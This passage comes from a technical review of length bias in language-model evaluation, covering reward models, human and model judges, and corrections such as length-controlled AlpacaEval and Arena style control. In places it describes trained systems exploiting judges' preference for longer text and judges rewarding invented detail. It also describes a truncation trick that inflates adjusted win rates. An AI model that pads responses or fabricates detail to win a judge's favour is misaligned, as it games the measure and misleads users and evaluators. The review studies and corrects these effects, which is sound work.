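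| Questions answered from the web | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The 2.0 per cent figure is probably too low, because training had lengthened the web answers so much that few groups contained responses from both before and after training. When the researchers kept the system closer to its starting point, the share of the improvement not due to length was 15.1 per cent, so length still accounted for most of it.

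The length-only result is more surprising, because a reward that ignored content did about as well as one learned from preferences. However, it does not prove that the extra words were padding or that the annotators simply picked the longer response. On web questions, the researchers also tested the longest of eight responses from the original system, which averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of the time. The system trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent, so the training seems to have changed what the responses said. The training penalised moving too far from the original system's way of writing, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that this pushed the system towards fuller descriptions instead of repetitive text. They did not count claims, so this explanation is untested.

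No remedy they tried worked on all three collections. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often nearly removed the correlation with length on two collections, but left a correlation of 0.62 on the conversations. Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem either. Other researchers had found that such methods also lengthened responses, including those of the Tülu 2 chat models.

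Newer systems show the same pattern. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.533 between length and reward in a standard reward model, and its correction lowered that only to 0.468. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning increased the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses on the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A corrected method raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. According to the paper, standard training brought no larger gains overall, so the extra thousand tokens were not necessary for the improvement.

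### Correcting for length without removing useful words

A correction can also go too far, because some questions need long answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old, where they expect people to want detail, with the question of what gives garlic its spice. Their reward model calculates a quality score, trained to be independent of length, and a length score. It combines them as

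reward = quality score + w × length score

where w depends on the prompt. The model learns w from the preference data, so length can count heavily for one question and hardly at all for another.

They compared this adaptive model with an uncorrected one and with two corrections that treat every question alike. One balances the training data. The other, Odin, calculates a separate length score and discards it. The last two columns describe dialogue systems trained with each reward model. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the remainder were ties.

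| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when people chose the shorter response | Errors when people chose the longer response | Tokens per response | Won / lost against uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64% | 19% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37% | 44% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39% | 45% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
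| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 47% | 30% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

Balancing the data produced the shortest responses but did worst against the uncorrected system, so shortening responses does not in itself improve them. The adaptive model did better than both uniform corrections, and again in four further tests on other data or other base models, but it was more accurate than the uncorrected model in only one of those four.

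The evidence that the adaptive model recognises which questions need length is also indirect. Bu and colleagues classified each question by whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter of its two responses, so the error columns show whether each model favours longer or shorter responses, but little about the questions themselves. A separate test on four discussion forums supports their claim better, because the adaptive model relied more on length in the forums where human ratings did too.

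Penalising every token can cause harm that is harder to notice. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a reward that fell with each extra token. As they increased the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

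Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging. A phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" adds no claim about the subject, so an evaluator who counts claims would treat it as padding. But it helps the user judge how far to trust the answer, so an evaluator should not count its removal as a gain.

They also rechecked a published correction for length bias that had seemed to work. Pooled over all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt on one benchmark, the four most advanced reward models now gave longer responses lower scores, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had succeeded. They recommend checking the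 trained system's own responses for changes in accuracy, confidence and flattery as well as length.

### Signs of padding

The most direct sign of padding is that length rises while the number of claims stays flat. An evaluator can run the old and new versions of a system on the same prompts, count the distinct claims that are true and relevant, and calculate

claims per 100 extra words = 100 × (C₂ − C₁) / (L₂ − L₁)

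where C is the average number of claims, L is the average length in words, and 1 and 2 mark the old and new versions. If responses grow from 40 words with 3.0 claims to 80 words with 3.1, the extra words supply 0.25 claims per 100, compared with 7.5 per 100 in the old responses. Some of the new text may still explain the same claims more clearly, so the evaluator should read a sample before calling it padding.

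Repeated phrases are another sign, and the evaluator should look for them across responses as well as within each one. The chatbot in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* could not repeat a three-token sequence within a response, but it reused the same phrases across its conversations. In 100 conversations it used "do you have" 110 times and "have any hobbies" 34 times. In the same number of turns, humans used the first phrase 6 times and never used the second. The evaluators probably missed this because they judged short conversations separately. The paper gives no counts for the version without a minimum length, so the minimum may not be the cause of the repetition.

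A plot of response lengths can reveal a minimum length that a paper does not mention, because responses bunch just above it. With a minimum of 20 tokens, the same chatbot averaged 21.3, so it typically stopped almost as soon as the rule allowed. People have no reason to stop just above a particular number. The evaluator needs to count in the system's own tokens, because the bunching may disappear in a word count. Bunching shows that a rule is setting the length, but the added words could still be informative.

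The evaluator can also shorten a sample of responses and check what was lost, much as YapBench compares responses with minimal answers. If a response keeps every relevant claim, condition and expression of doubt at half its length, the removed half added no relevant information. Someone who has not seen the original should list the claims in the shortened version, since a reader who knows the original may fill in missing claims from memory.

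These signs don't show whether anyone meant to inflate the figure. The minimum-length rule was a deliberate choice, but the team reported it, tested it and published results without it. Reward training lengthens responses as a side effect, often against the developers' wishes. It would be gaming the measure to give one system a minimum length, or an instruction to write at length, solely because a paper will present length as informativeness. The responses might look the same in all three cases, so evidence of intent has to come from the decoding settings, the instructions given to each system and the reasons for choosing them. Whatever the intention, an evaluator with access to the systems can rerun the comparison with the same minimum length and instructions for all of them and see how much of the length difference remains.

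## Why people and model judges favour longer responses

If people or model judges respond to length itself, their scores would agree with average response length whether or not longer responses contained more information. It would then be circular for an evaluator to defend the measure by citing that agreement as evidence that length reflects something raters value.

A simple model shows how strong the false agreement can be. Suppose that

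score = information + b × length + noise

where information, length and noise are unrelated to each other and each has a standard deviation of 1, and b is the weight that raters give to length. The correlation between score and length is b / √(2 + b²). If raters give length half as much weight as information, the correlation is 0.33, and if they give it equal weight, 0.58. Length has no connection with information in this example, so either figure would mislead. Hiring more raters makes matters worse. Averaging their scores reduces the noise but not a bias they share, and with no noise at all the second correlation would rise to 0.71.

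### People

Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024) found this bias in *EmPO* when they trained a language model, Zephyr-7B, to respond to people's accounts of emotional experiences. Responses averaged 65 characters for humans, 63 for the trained model and 152 for the untrained baseline. Raters with a background in psychology or social work scored responses to 135 conversations from 0 to 100 on four qualities. The baseline scored higher than both the trained model and the humans on all four.

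The researchers then added a second baseline, the same model with a token limit and an instruction to write shorter messages. Its responses averaged 75 characters. The table gives effect sizes, calculated as the difference between two average ratings divided by their standard deviation. A positive value means the first source in the column heading scored higher.

| Quality | 152-character baseline against people | 75-character baseline against people | 152-character against 75-character baseline |
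|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of emotion | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Appropriateness to the situation | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Naturalness | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Engagingness | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

Halving the length of the baseline's responses removed about half of its lead over people on appropriateness and all of its lead on engagingness. Sotolar and colleagues partly attribute the original lead to a preference for longer responses that other researchers had already documented. That is plausible, but a response cut from 152 characters to 75 also has less room to show understanding, so some of the drop may be deserved. The procedure also differed, because raters usually saw the longer baseline's responses in the same batch as human ones, but the researchers did not batch the shorter baseline's responses with those from other sources. Most of the differences they tested were no longer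 statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The automatic scores moved in the opposite direction to the human ratings. One of them measures the difference in empathy level between a system's responses and human responses, so lower is better. It improved from 1.055 for the longer baseline to 0.786 for the shorter system, almost entirely because one of its three components fell from 1.441 to 0.660. The human responses used for comparison were short, which puts a wordy system at a disadvantage. An evaluator comparing the same two sets of responses would therefore find that the longer ones were better according to the human ratings but worse according to this automatic score.

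Length can also affect whether people believe a response. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured people's confidence in a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Longer explanations increased that confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

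A rater's confidence in an answer is hard to separate from their rating of its informativeness, although the two are different. Judging informativeness requires deciding which claims are true, so a rater who cannot check them may credit a long explanation with accuracy it lacks. Confidence also depends on what the explanation says. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

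### Early tests of model judges

Replacing people with model judges does not remove length bias. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested model judges with answers that restated their own lists in new words, and reported a bias towards longer text. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did, at least in the setting they studied, and proposed a measure of the bias. Comparing a judge with people shows whether it is a good substitute for them, but not whether either is free of length bias, because a judge that favoured length exactly as much as people do would agree with them perfectly.

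Judges of spoken responses have the same bias. *AudioJudge* (2025) used pairs of spoken responses with equal ratings, for which an unbiased judge should favour neither length. Every model tested chose the longer response significantly more often. The paper argues that this bias hardly affects the ranking of whole systems, because it mainly matters when two responses are close in quality (ties made up about 20 per cent of the data) and because it did not favour any particular system. The second reason holds only if no system's responses are much longer than the others'.

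### Padding and completeness

A judge may choose the longer response because the shorter one leaves something out. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) distinguished this from a preference for padding by lengthening some responses and shortening others.

For the first test, a language model wrote responses to 50 questions and a longer version of each, meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The shorter responses averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. For the second test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each one off at the end of a sentence, leaving an average of 182. The longer text was a little under three times as long as the shorter one in both tests, but it contained more of the answer only in the second.

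Five model judges compared the two versions in each pair and could declare a tie. For the expanded responses, Soumik calculated

length bias = share of pairs won by the longer response − share won by the shorter

The result is +1 if a judge always prefers the longer response and −1 if it always prefers the shorter. For the truncated responses, he reported how often each judge chose the complete version. He ran the tests with a plain prompt and with several more elaborate ones. For the detailed prompt in the table, he asked the judge to reason step by step and score five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning, then repeated the comparison with the responses in the opposite order.

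| Judge | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, detailed prompt | Chose the complete response, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

The truncation test alone cannot show that a judge recognises completeness, since a judge that always chose the longer text would get a perfect score. The two tests together show that judges can recognise missing content and still favour padding. Gemini 2.5 Pro's length bias of +0.40 means that it chose the longer response in at most 70 per cent of the expanded pairs, but it chose the complete response in every truncated pair. Even Llama, the most biased judge, chose the longer text in 88 per cent of the truncated pairs, where that text was more complete, against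 at most 72 per cent of the expanded pairs.

The samples are small. Claude's figure of −0.12 is a margin of six pairs out of 50, and GPT-4o's is a margin of two, so neither is good evidence that the judge prefers shorter responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer response by 12 pairs. If it declared no ties, it chose the longer response 31 times and the shorter one 19 times, and an unbiased judge would produce a split at least that uneven about 12 per cent of the time. The results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much less likely to be due to chance.

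The expanded pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the version meant to be longer came out shorter. A judge that preferred the longer text in those pairs was choosing the original response, not rewarding padding. Soumik at first scored the pairs by position, as if the expanded version were always longer, and later corrected the scores to use actual length. One summary in the paper still says that all the judges preferred concise responses, which the corrected figures contradict. An evaluator who repeats the test should count the words in both versions before scoring. Someone should also read the expansions, because an added explanation can help a user even if it contains no new fact.

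Soumik ran the judges between April and June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently. The results vary so much with the model and the prompt that evaluators should test the exact judge and prompt they plan to use.

The detailed prompt increased the preference for longer text in four of the five judges. On a separate set of 400 comparisons, it also changed how often the judges agreed with people: from 58.0 to 69.5 per cent for Claude, from 63.5 to 71.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 65.0 to 69.5 for Llama, from 65.0 to 65.7 for GPT-4o, and from 66.0 to 65.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement rose for the four judges that became more biased towards length, and fell slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which became less biased. People's own preference for length could explain this pattern, but so could other effects of the prompt, which changed how often the judges declared ties. The changes for GPT-4o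 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also too small to mean much. Because a judge can agree with people more often while becoming more biased towards length, high agreement does not show that a judge is free of length bias.

A preference for formatting can also be mistaken for length bias. Soumik gave the judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges preferred the formatted version by margins of +0.40 to +0.76, on the same scale as length bias, while GPT-4o's margin was +0.10. On 30 of these pairs, the same four judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for two people. If a wordy system also uses more headings and lists, the evaluator should remove the formatting from both systems' responses before concluding that a judge favours longer responses.

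### Richer answers that are wrong

A judge may reward detail without checking whether it is true. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge answers to questions about images. One question was about the name of a park. The correct answer was that the image did not show the name, while the other answer gave an invented name that was supposedly on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the name could not be determined.

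Zou and colleagues call this "informativeness bias", but they use the word differently from how this report has used it so far. They call an answer informative if it goes well beyond a minimal reply by adding facts, explanations or examples, whether or not these are correct, a quality better called "richness".

To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o pick the richer of two answers without seeing the image. They then split the comparisons by whether people had preferred the richer answer. When people preferred the richer answer, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with them 85.3 per cent of the time. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed 26.3 per cent of the time, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The gap between the two rates was 59.0 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

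Length explains only part of this gap. When the researchers kept only pairs of nearly equal length, it narrowed to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Matching responses for length therefore does not stop a judge from preferring the one with more invented detail.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. GPT-4o decided which answers were richer and was also one of the judges, so part of its gap may reflect agreement with itself, though other models had large gaps too. Zou and colleagues treat people's choices as unbiased and assume that people who rejected the richer answer did so because it was wrong, but some may have wanted a shorter one. These judges made little use of the images. GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5 per cent of the time with the image and 65.5 per cent without it. A judge of text conversations may use the available evidence more easily, but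 it will still often lack the facts needed to check a claim.

Giving a judge a reference answer can help or hurt. When GPT-4o wrote its own answer and used it as a reference, it did better on the comparisons where people had rejected the richer answer, but its overall agreement fell from 66.5 to 65.1 per cent because it began to reject correct details that its reference did not mention. When it instead corrected both candidate answers and merged them into one reference, overall agreement rose to 75.8 per cent. Agreement where people had rejected the richer answer rose from 26.3 to 45.3 per cent, which is still worse than guessing. A dialogue evaluator who gives a judge a list of needed facts should therefore tell it not to mark down true and relevant additions.

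### The argument that judges reward information

The evidence so far treats a preference for length as a fault. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly prefer longer responses because they contain more information. They divide the quality that a judge sees in a response into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

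Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the response. It depends on factors such as consistency and the absence of offensive language, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which reflects how varied the response is given the instruction. If they are right, length affects a judge's choice mainly through information mass, and raters' preference for longer responses is evidence for length as a proxy for informativeness.

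The main experiments used AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares responses to 805 instructions with reference responses. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the responses, supplied the references and acted as the judge. With no special instructions, GPT-4's responses were compared with its own references, so its win rate was 50 per cent by definition.

The copy-paste test tripled each response by repeating its text. The entropy stayed the same, but the win rate fell below 50 per cent, so GPT-4 did not reward length alone. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss of consistency, which they treat as part of desirability. They also asked for long responses full of trivia and unrelated anecdotes, and these also lost heavily.

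They then varied the amount of information by asking for concise or detailed responses. In a final prompt, which they called "Quality Enhancement", they asked for a richly detailed, relevant, logical and thorough response. For these three conditions, 25 people who worked with language models also compared the responses with the references.

| Instruction | Win rate with GPT-4 as judge | Win rate with people as judges |
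|---|---|---|
| Concise | 15.96% | 10.81% |
| None | 50.00% | – |
| Detailed | 65.83% | 61.61% |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.16% | 66.70% |

Win rates rose with entropy from concise to original to detailed responses, as the theory predicts. People preferred the responses in the same order as GPT-4, but rejected the concise ones even more often. This complicates the finding by Saito and colleagues that GPT-4 favours length more than people do. It also suggests that some longer responses were more useful, since the concise prompt limited the model to the most crucial points.

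The Quality Enhancement prompt raised GPT-4's win rate by 20 points without any change to the model. It also raised Llama 3 70B's from 34.32 to 56.50 per cent and GPT-3.5's from 15.47 to 29.89. A researcher who gives one system such a prompt and the others a plain one could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for a better system. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from information, because the prompt asked for detail, relevance and logic together. Adjusted for length, the win rate for the same GPT-4 responses was 49.37 per cent, though Hu and colleagues reject that adjustment because people preferred the responses too.

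### Limits of the argument

The copy-paste test shows less than it seems to, because three identical copies are an obvious defect. A judge can reject them and still favour fluent padding, as some of Soumik's judges did. Some judges do not even reject the copies. The repeated responses had a much higher win rate when Hu and colleagues used the smaller Llama3-8B as the judge. They also give an example in which GPT-4 itself preferred a very long answer on whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a much shorter one. They accept that excessive length had inflated the long answer's apparent quality.

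The division of quality into two parts is also hard to test, because the researchers measure information mass but not desirability. They can attribute a win by a response with more entropy to its information, and a loss to lower desirability. Their results for responses of different lengths show this difficulty. They asked GPT-4 for responses in five ranges of length and compared each set with GPT-4's original responses, which averaged 364 words.

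| Words per response | Entropy per response | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.73% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.34% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.58% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.20% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 66.98% |

From the fourth row to the fifth, entropy rises but the win rate falls. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long responses become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. This may well be true, but it contradicts their definition of desirability as independent of length.

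The table also gives little support for using word count to measure the amount of information. Responses in the last row are six times as long as those in the first, but their entropy is only about a quarter higher. The first 209 extra words add 0.071 to the entropy, and the last 205 add 0.012. These entropy values are not in the bits defined earlier. At the 4 bits per word that Bergey and DeDeo found in conversation, even the shortest responses would carry nearly 600 bits. The figures can therefore show that longer responses have higher entropy, but not that they contain a quarter more of what a user wants to know.

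Like the other entropy measures, conditional entropy does not reflect whether a statement is true or relevant. The responses full of unrelated anecdotes had about the same entropy as the originals, but GPT-4 clearly preferred the originals. Hu and colleagues count relevance and correctness as part of desirability, so informativeness depends on both of their components, but by their definitions only one is connected with length. Even if their account is right, a higher average length shows only that a system's responses probably have more entropy, not that the user learned more.

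### Checking whether information explains the preference

An evaluator with claim counts can test the argument without using entropy. If raters prefer longer responses only because they contain more information, then among responses with the same number of true, relevant and new claims, length should make no difference to the score. The partial correlation estimates what remains of the relation between length and score once claims are taken into account:

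partial correlation = (r_LS − r_LC × r_CS) / √[(1 − r_LC²) × (1 − r_CS²)]

Here r_LS is the correlation between length and score, r_LC between length and claims, and r_CS between claims and score. The evaluator should compute all three within each prompt, for the reasons given earlier.

Suppose response length correlates at 0.5 with raters' scores and at 0.6 with the number of claims in a response. If the number of claims correlates at 0.8 with the scores, the partial correlation between length and scores, controlling for claims, is 0.04, and information accounts for almost all of the raters' apparent preference for length. If the number of claims correlates at only 0.3 with the scores, the partial correlation is 0.42, and most of the preference has some other source. That source may still be legitimate, such as a clearer explanation or a kinder tone. Errors in the claim counts also leave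 some partial correlation even when raters care only about information.

The evaluator can then test the raters by padding a sample of responses, checking that the number of claims has not changed, and asking the raters to compare the two versions. If they prefer the padded one, their agreement with length is not evidence that length measures information. If they show no such preference and the partial correlation is close to zero, the evaluator has good reason to trust the raters, but also has claim counts, which measure information more directly than length does.

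## Comparing systems of different length, and reporting length

If raters favour longer responses, a system can win a comparison just by writing more. The simplest safeguard is to give every system the same word limit. This needs no statistics, and it matches real use when a product has room for only a short reply.

### A shared word limit

A length limit sets only a maximum, and systems can write responses of very different lengths under it, as the five models in *RECOM* did. An evaluator who sets a limit therefore still has to report the actual response lengths.

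Some responses will also exceed the length limit, and there is no neutral way to handle them. Cutting them off penalises a system that puts its answer last. Asking again until the response fits gives the wordier system extra attempts. Counting them as failures measures whether a system follows the limit, which may matter for the product but has little to do with informativeness. Whichever rule the evaluator picks, they should report the share of responses that exceeded the limit.

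The choice of length limit can also determine which system scores higher. Suppose that in 20 words system A supplies two of the facts a user needs and system B supplies three, but in 80 words A supplies six and B four. A test at only one of these limits would not show that the ranking reverses. If the budget allows, it is better to run both systems at several limits and plot the number of needed facts supplied against actual response length.

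### References of similar length

AdapAlpaca, which Hu and colleagues built on the AlpacaEval benchmark, matches the reference response to the length of the tested system's response instead of restricting that length. GPT-4 wrote reference responses in five ranges: 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each response with the reference from the same range.

Hu and colleagues used this to check the gains from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a system on human preferences without a separate reward model. They tested three sizes of the Tülu 2 chat model before and after DPO.

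| Model size | Words per response | AlpacaEval win rate | Gain | AdapAlpaca win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60% → 8.33% | 4.73 | 5.84% → 9.04% | 3.20 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35% → 10.82% | 6.47 | 8.07% → 13.17% | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34% → 15.67% | 8.33 | 10.94% → 17.90% | 6.96 |

In percentage points, the gains shrank by 32, 21 and 16 per cent, so most of the improvement remained. But these figures probably understate how much the gains shrank. All the models did better on AdapAlpaca, because AlpacaEval's usual references average 363 words, and a given improvement adds more points when the win rate starts closer to 50 per cent. Using odds, the ratio of wins to losses, accounts for this. DPO multiplied the 7B model's odds by 2.4 on AlpacaEval and by 1.6 on AdapAlpaca. In log odds, the three gains shrank by 47, 44 and 33 per cent.

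The matching is rough, however. GPT-4's references averaged 146 words in the lowest range and 355 in the next, so lengthening a response from 199 to 201 words can mean comparing it with a reference more than twice as long as before. The Tülu 2 averages before DPO were close to the boundary between these ranges. After DPO, more responses probably fell into the second range, where many would have been shorter than their references, and this may account for some of the shrinkage.

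Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the references to set lengths. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a response to a set length may change its quality. A question that needs ten words has no good 900-word answer, so a wordy system may be compared with a padded reference. A terse system also faces weak references, because the judge rarely preferred GPT-4's shortest references to its usual responses. Ranking two systems of very different length by win rate is therefore risky, because each is compared with different references.

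Ranges 200 words wide would also be useless for most conversation, because nearly every response would fall into the lowest one. An evaluator comparing two chatbots could instead keep only the prompts on which their responses differ in length by less than, say, 10 per cent. This discards many prompts, however, and those that remain may be unusual.

### Estimating the effect of length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, kept AlpacaEval's original comparisons and estimated what the win rate would have been if both responses had been equally long. They used logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum s into a probability:

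logistic(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of zero gives 50 per cent, and a positive sum gives more. For an evaluated system m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the model is

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general advantage of m over the baseline. It is negative if m is worse.

In the length term, d is the length of m's response minus the length of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of d over the test set. The tanh function is 0 when the lengths are equal, 0.76 when m's response is one standard deviation longer, and 0.96 when it is two longer, and it never reaches 1. As m's response grows longer than the baseline's, each extra word changes the term less than the one before. The weight φ, which the researchers fit separately for each system, measures how strongly the judge's choices vary with length.

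The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. γ_x describes the instruction, and ψ_m − ψ_b describes how much the result for m depends on it. γ_x is estimated once from all the systems on the leaderboard and then reused, so adding a system doesn't change the scores of the others.

If the two responses were the same length, d would be 0 and the length term would vanish. This leaves

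adjusted win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50 per cent against itself, and if A scores 60 per cent against B, B scores 40 per cent against A. Dividing a win rate by length would generally remove both properties.

The numbers in this example are invented. The model term is −0.5, φ is 1.2, σ is 50 words and ψ_m − ψ_b is 1.

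| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words in m's response | 50 | 100 |
| Model term | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Length term | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| Instruction term | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Sum | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Predicted chance of winning | 67% | 59% |
| Sum with the length term at zero | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Predicted chance at equal length | 45% | 31% |

Over the two prompts, the win rate is 63 per cent before the adjustment and 38 per cent after. The judge preferred the system, but length accounts for its lead in the regression.

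### What the adjustment changed

Dubois and colleagues tested the method on models from 2023 and early 2024. They asked each model either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as it could without leaving out necessary information. Ideally neither instruction would change the score much, because the model is the same. The table shows each win rate before and after the adjustment.

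| Model | Concise responses | Ordinary responses | Detailed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023, the baseline) | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

Among these four models, the adjustment worked best for Mixtral, whose adjusted score hardly moved, and worst for the June version of GPT-4, whose range narrowed only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Even after the adjustment, Claude 2.1 could match the June version of GPT-4 by writing in detail while GPT-4 answered normally. Some of that remaining gain may be deserved, since a request for detail can add useful information.

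The adjustment also changed the leaderboard rankings. The June version of GPT-4, which wrote little more than half as much as the baseline, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent. Several open models trained on preferences fell. Dubois and colleagues note that this is consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses, though it doesn't prove it.

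They then compared the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation between the rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase is encouraging but not conclusive, because its p-value was 0.07. Voters may also favour longer responses, so agreement with their votes cannot show that the adjustment removed the right amount of length bias. The researchers called the Arena only a "silver standard".

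### Style control at the Arena

The Arena soon began to adjust its own rankings. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced "style control". The Arena gives each model a strength β and predicts votes from the difference in strength, much as a reward model predicts preferences from its scores. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

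P(visitor prefers A) = logistic[β_A − β_B + γ₁Z₁ + γ₂Z₂ + γ₃Z₃ + γ₄Z₄]

The four features Z cover length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the feature is based on

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference between two responses' lengths by their combined length gives 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. This measure suits chatbots, where 20 extra tokens can double the length of a response.

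Length had the largest effect of the four style features. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the ranking model. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, so an evaluator can see how much a model's rank depends on style. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides the code, which also works on comparisons collected by others.

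The details have changed since 2024. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and how positive or negative a response sounds. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to unadjusted rankings by default, because style affected votes on search differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from conversations already under way. It found that these voters favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns, so it added a term for each bias. Both findings matter for dialogue evaluation, because a chatbot's responses normally follow earlier turns.

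Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking built on users' votes, which similarly controls for response length, formatting and loading time. Long responses usually take longer to produce, so the loading-time term may absorb part of the effect of length. YapBench instead penalises length directly, which makes sense only because its prompts need very short answers.

### Systems that are never the same length

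A length-adjusted win rate estimates how a system would do against the baseline if their responses were equally long. If the system always writes less than the baseline, the data include no such comparisons, and the regression has to extrapolate.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval cannot reliably adjust for length when a system's responses are all much shorter than the baseline's. If they are always between two and three standard deviations shorter, tanh(d / σ) stays between −0.96 and −0.995, so the length term is nearly constant at −φ. Ignoring the instruction term, a model term of 0 with φ = 1 gives a sum of about −1 on every prompt, and so does a model term of −1 with φ = 0. Both fit the judge's choices equally well, but the first gives an adjusted win rate of 50 per cent and the second gives 27 per cent, and the data are not enough to tell which is right.

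A developer could exploit this. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4 responses and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length, so the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. The published method therefore penalises large values of φ, so that the model term explains as much as it can. The penalty lowered the adjusted win rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the unadjusted figure.

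A simpler correction, the length-balanced win rate, does worse. It averages two win rates, one from the prompts where the system wrote more than the baseline and one from those where it wrote less. The truncation trick raised it by 40.8 points because each group counts for half the score, however few prompts it contains. If a hypothetical system writes more on only 6 of 200 prompts, a single changed verdict among those 6 moves the score by 8.3 points, compared with about a quarter of a point among the other 194.

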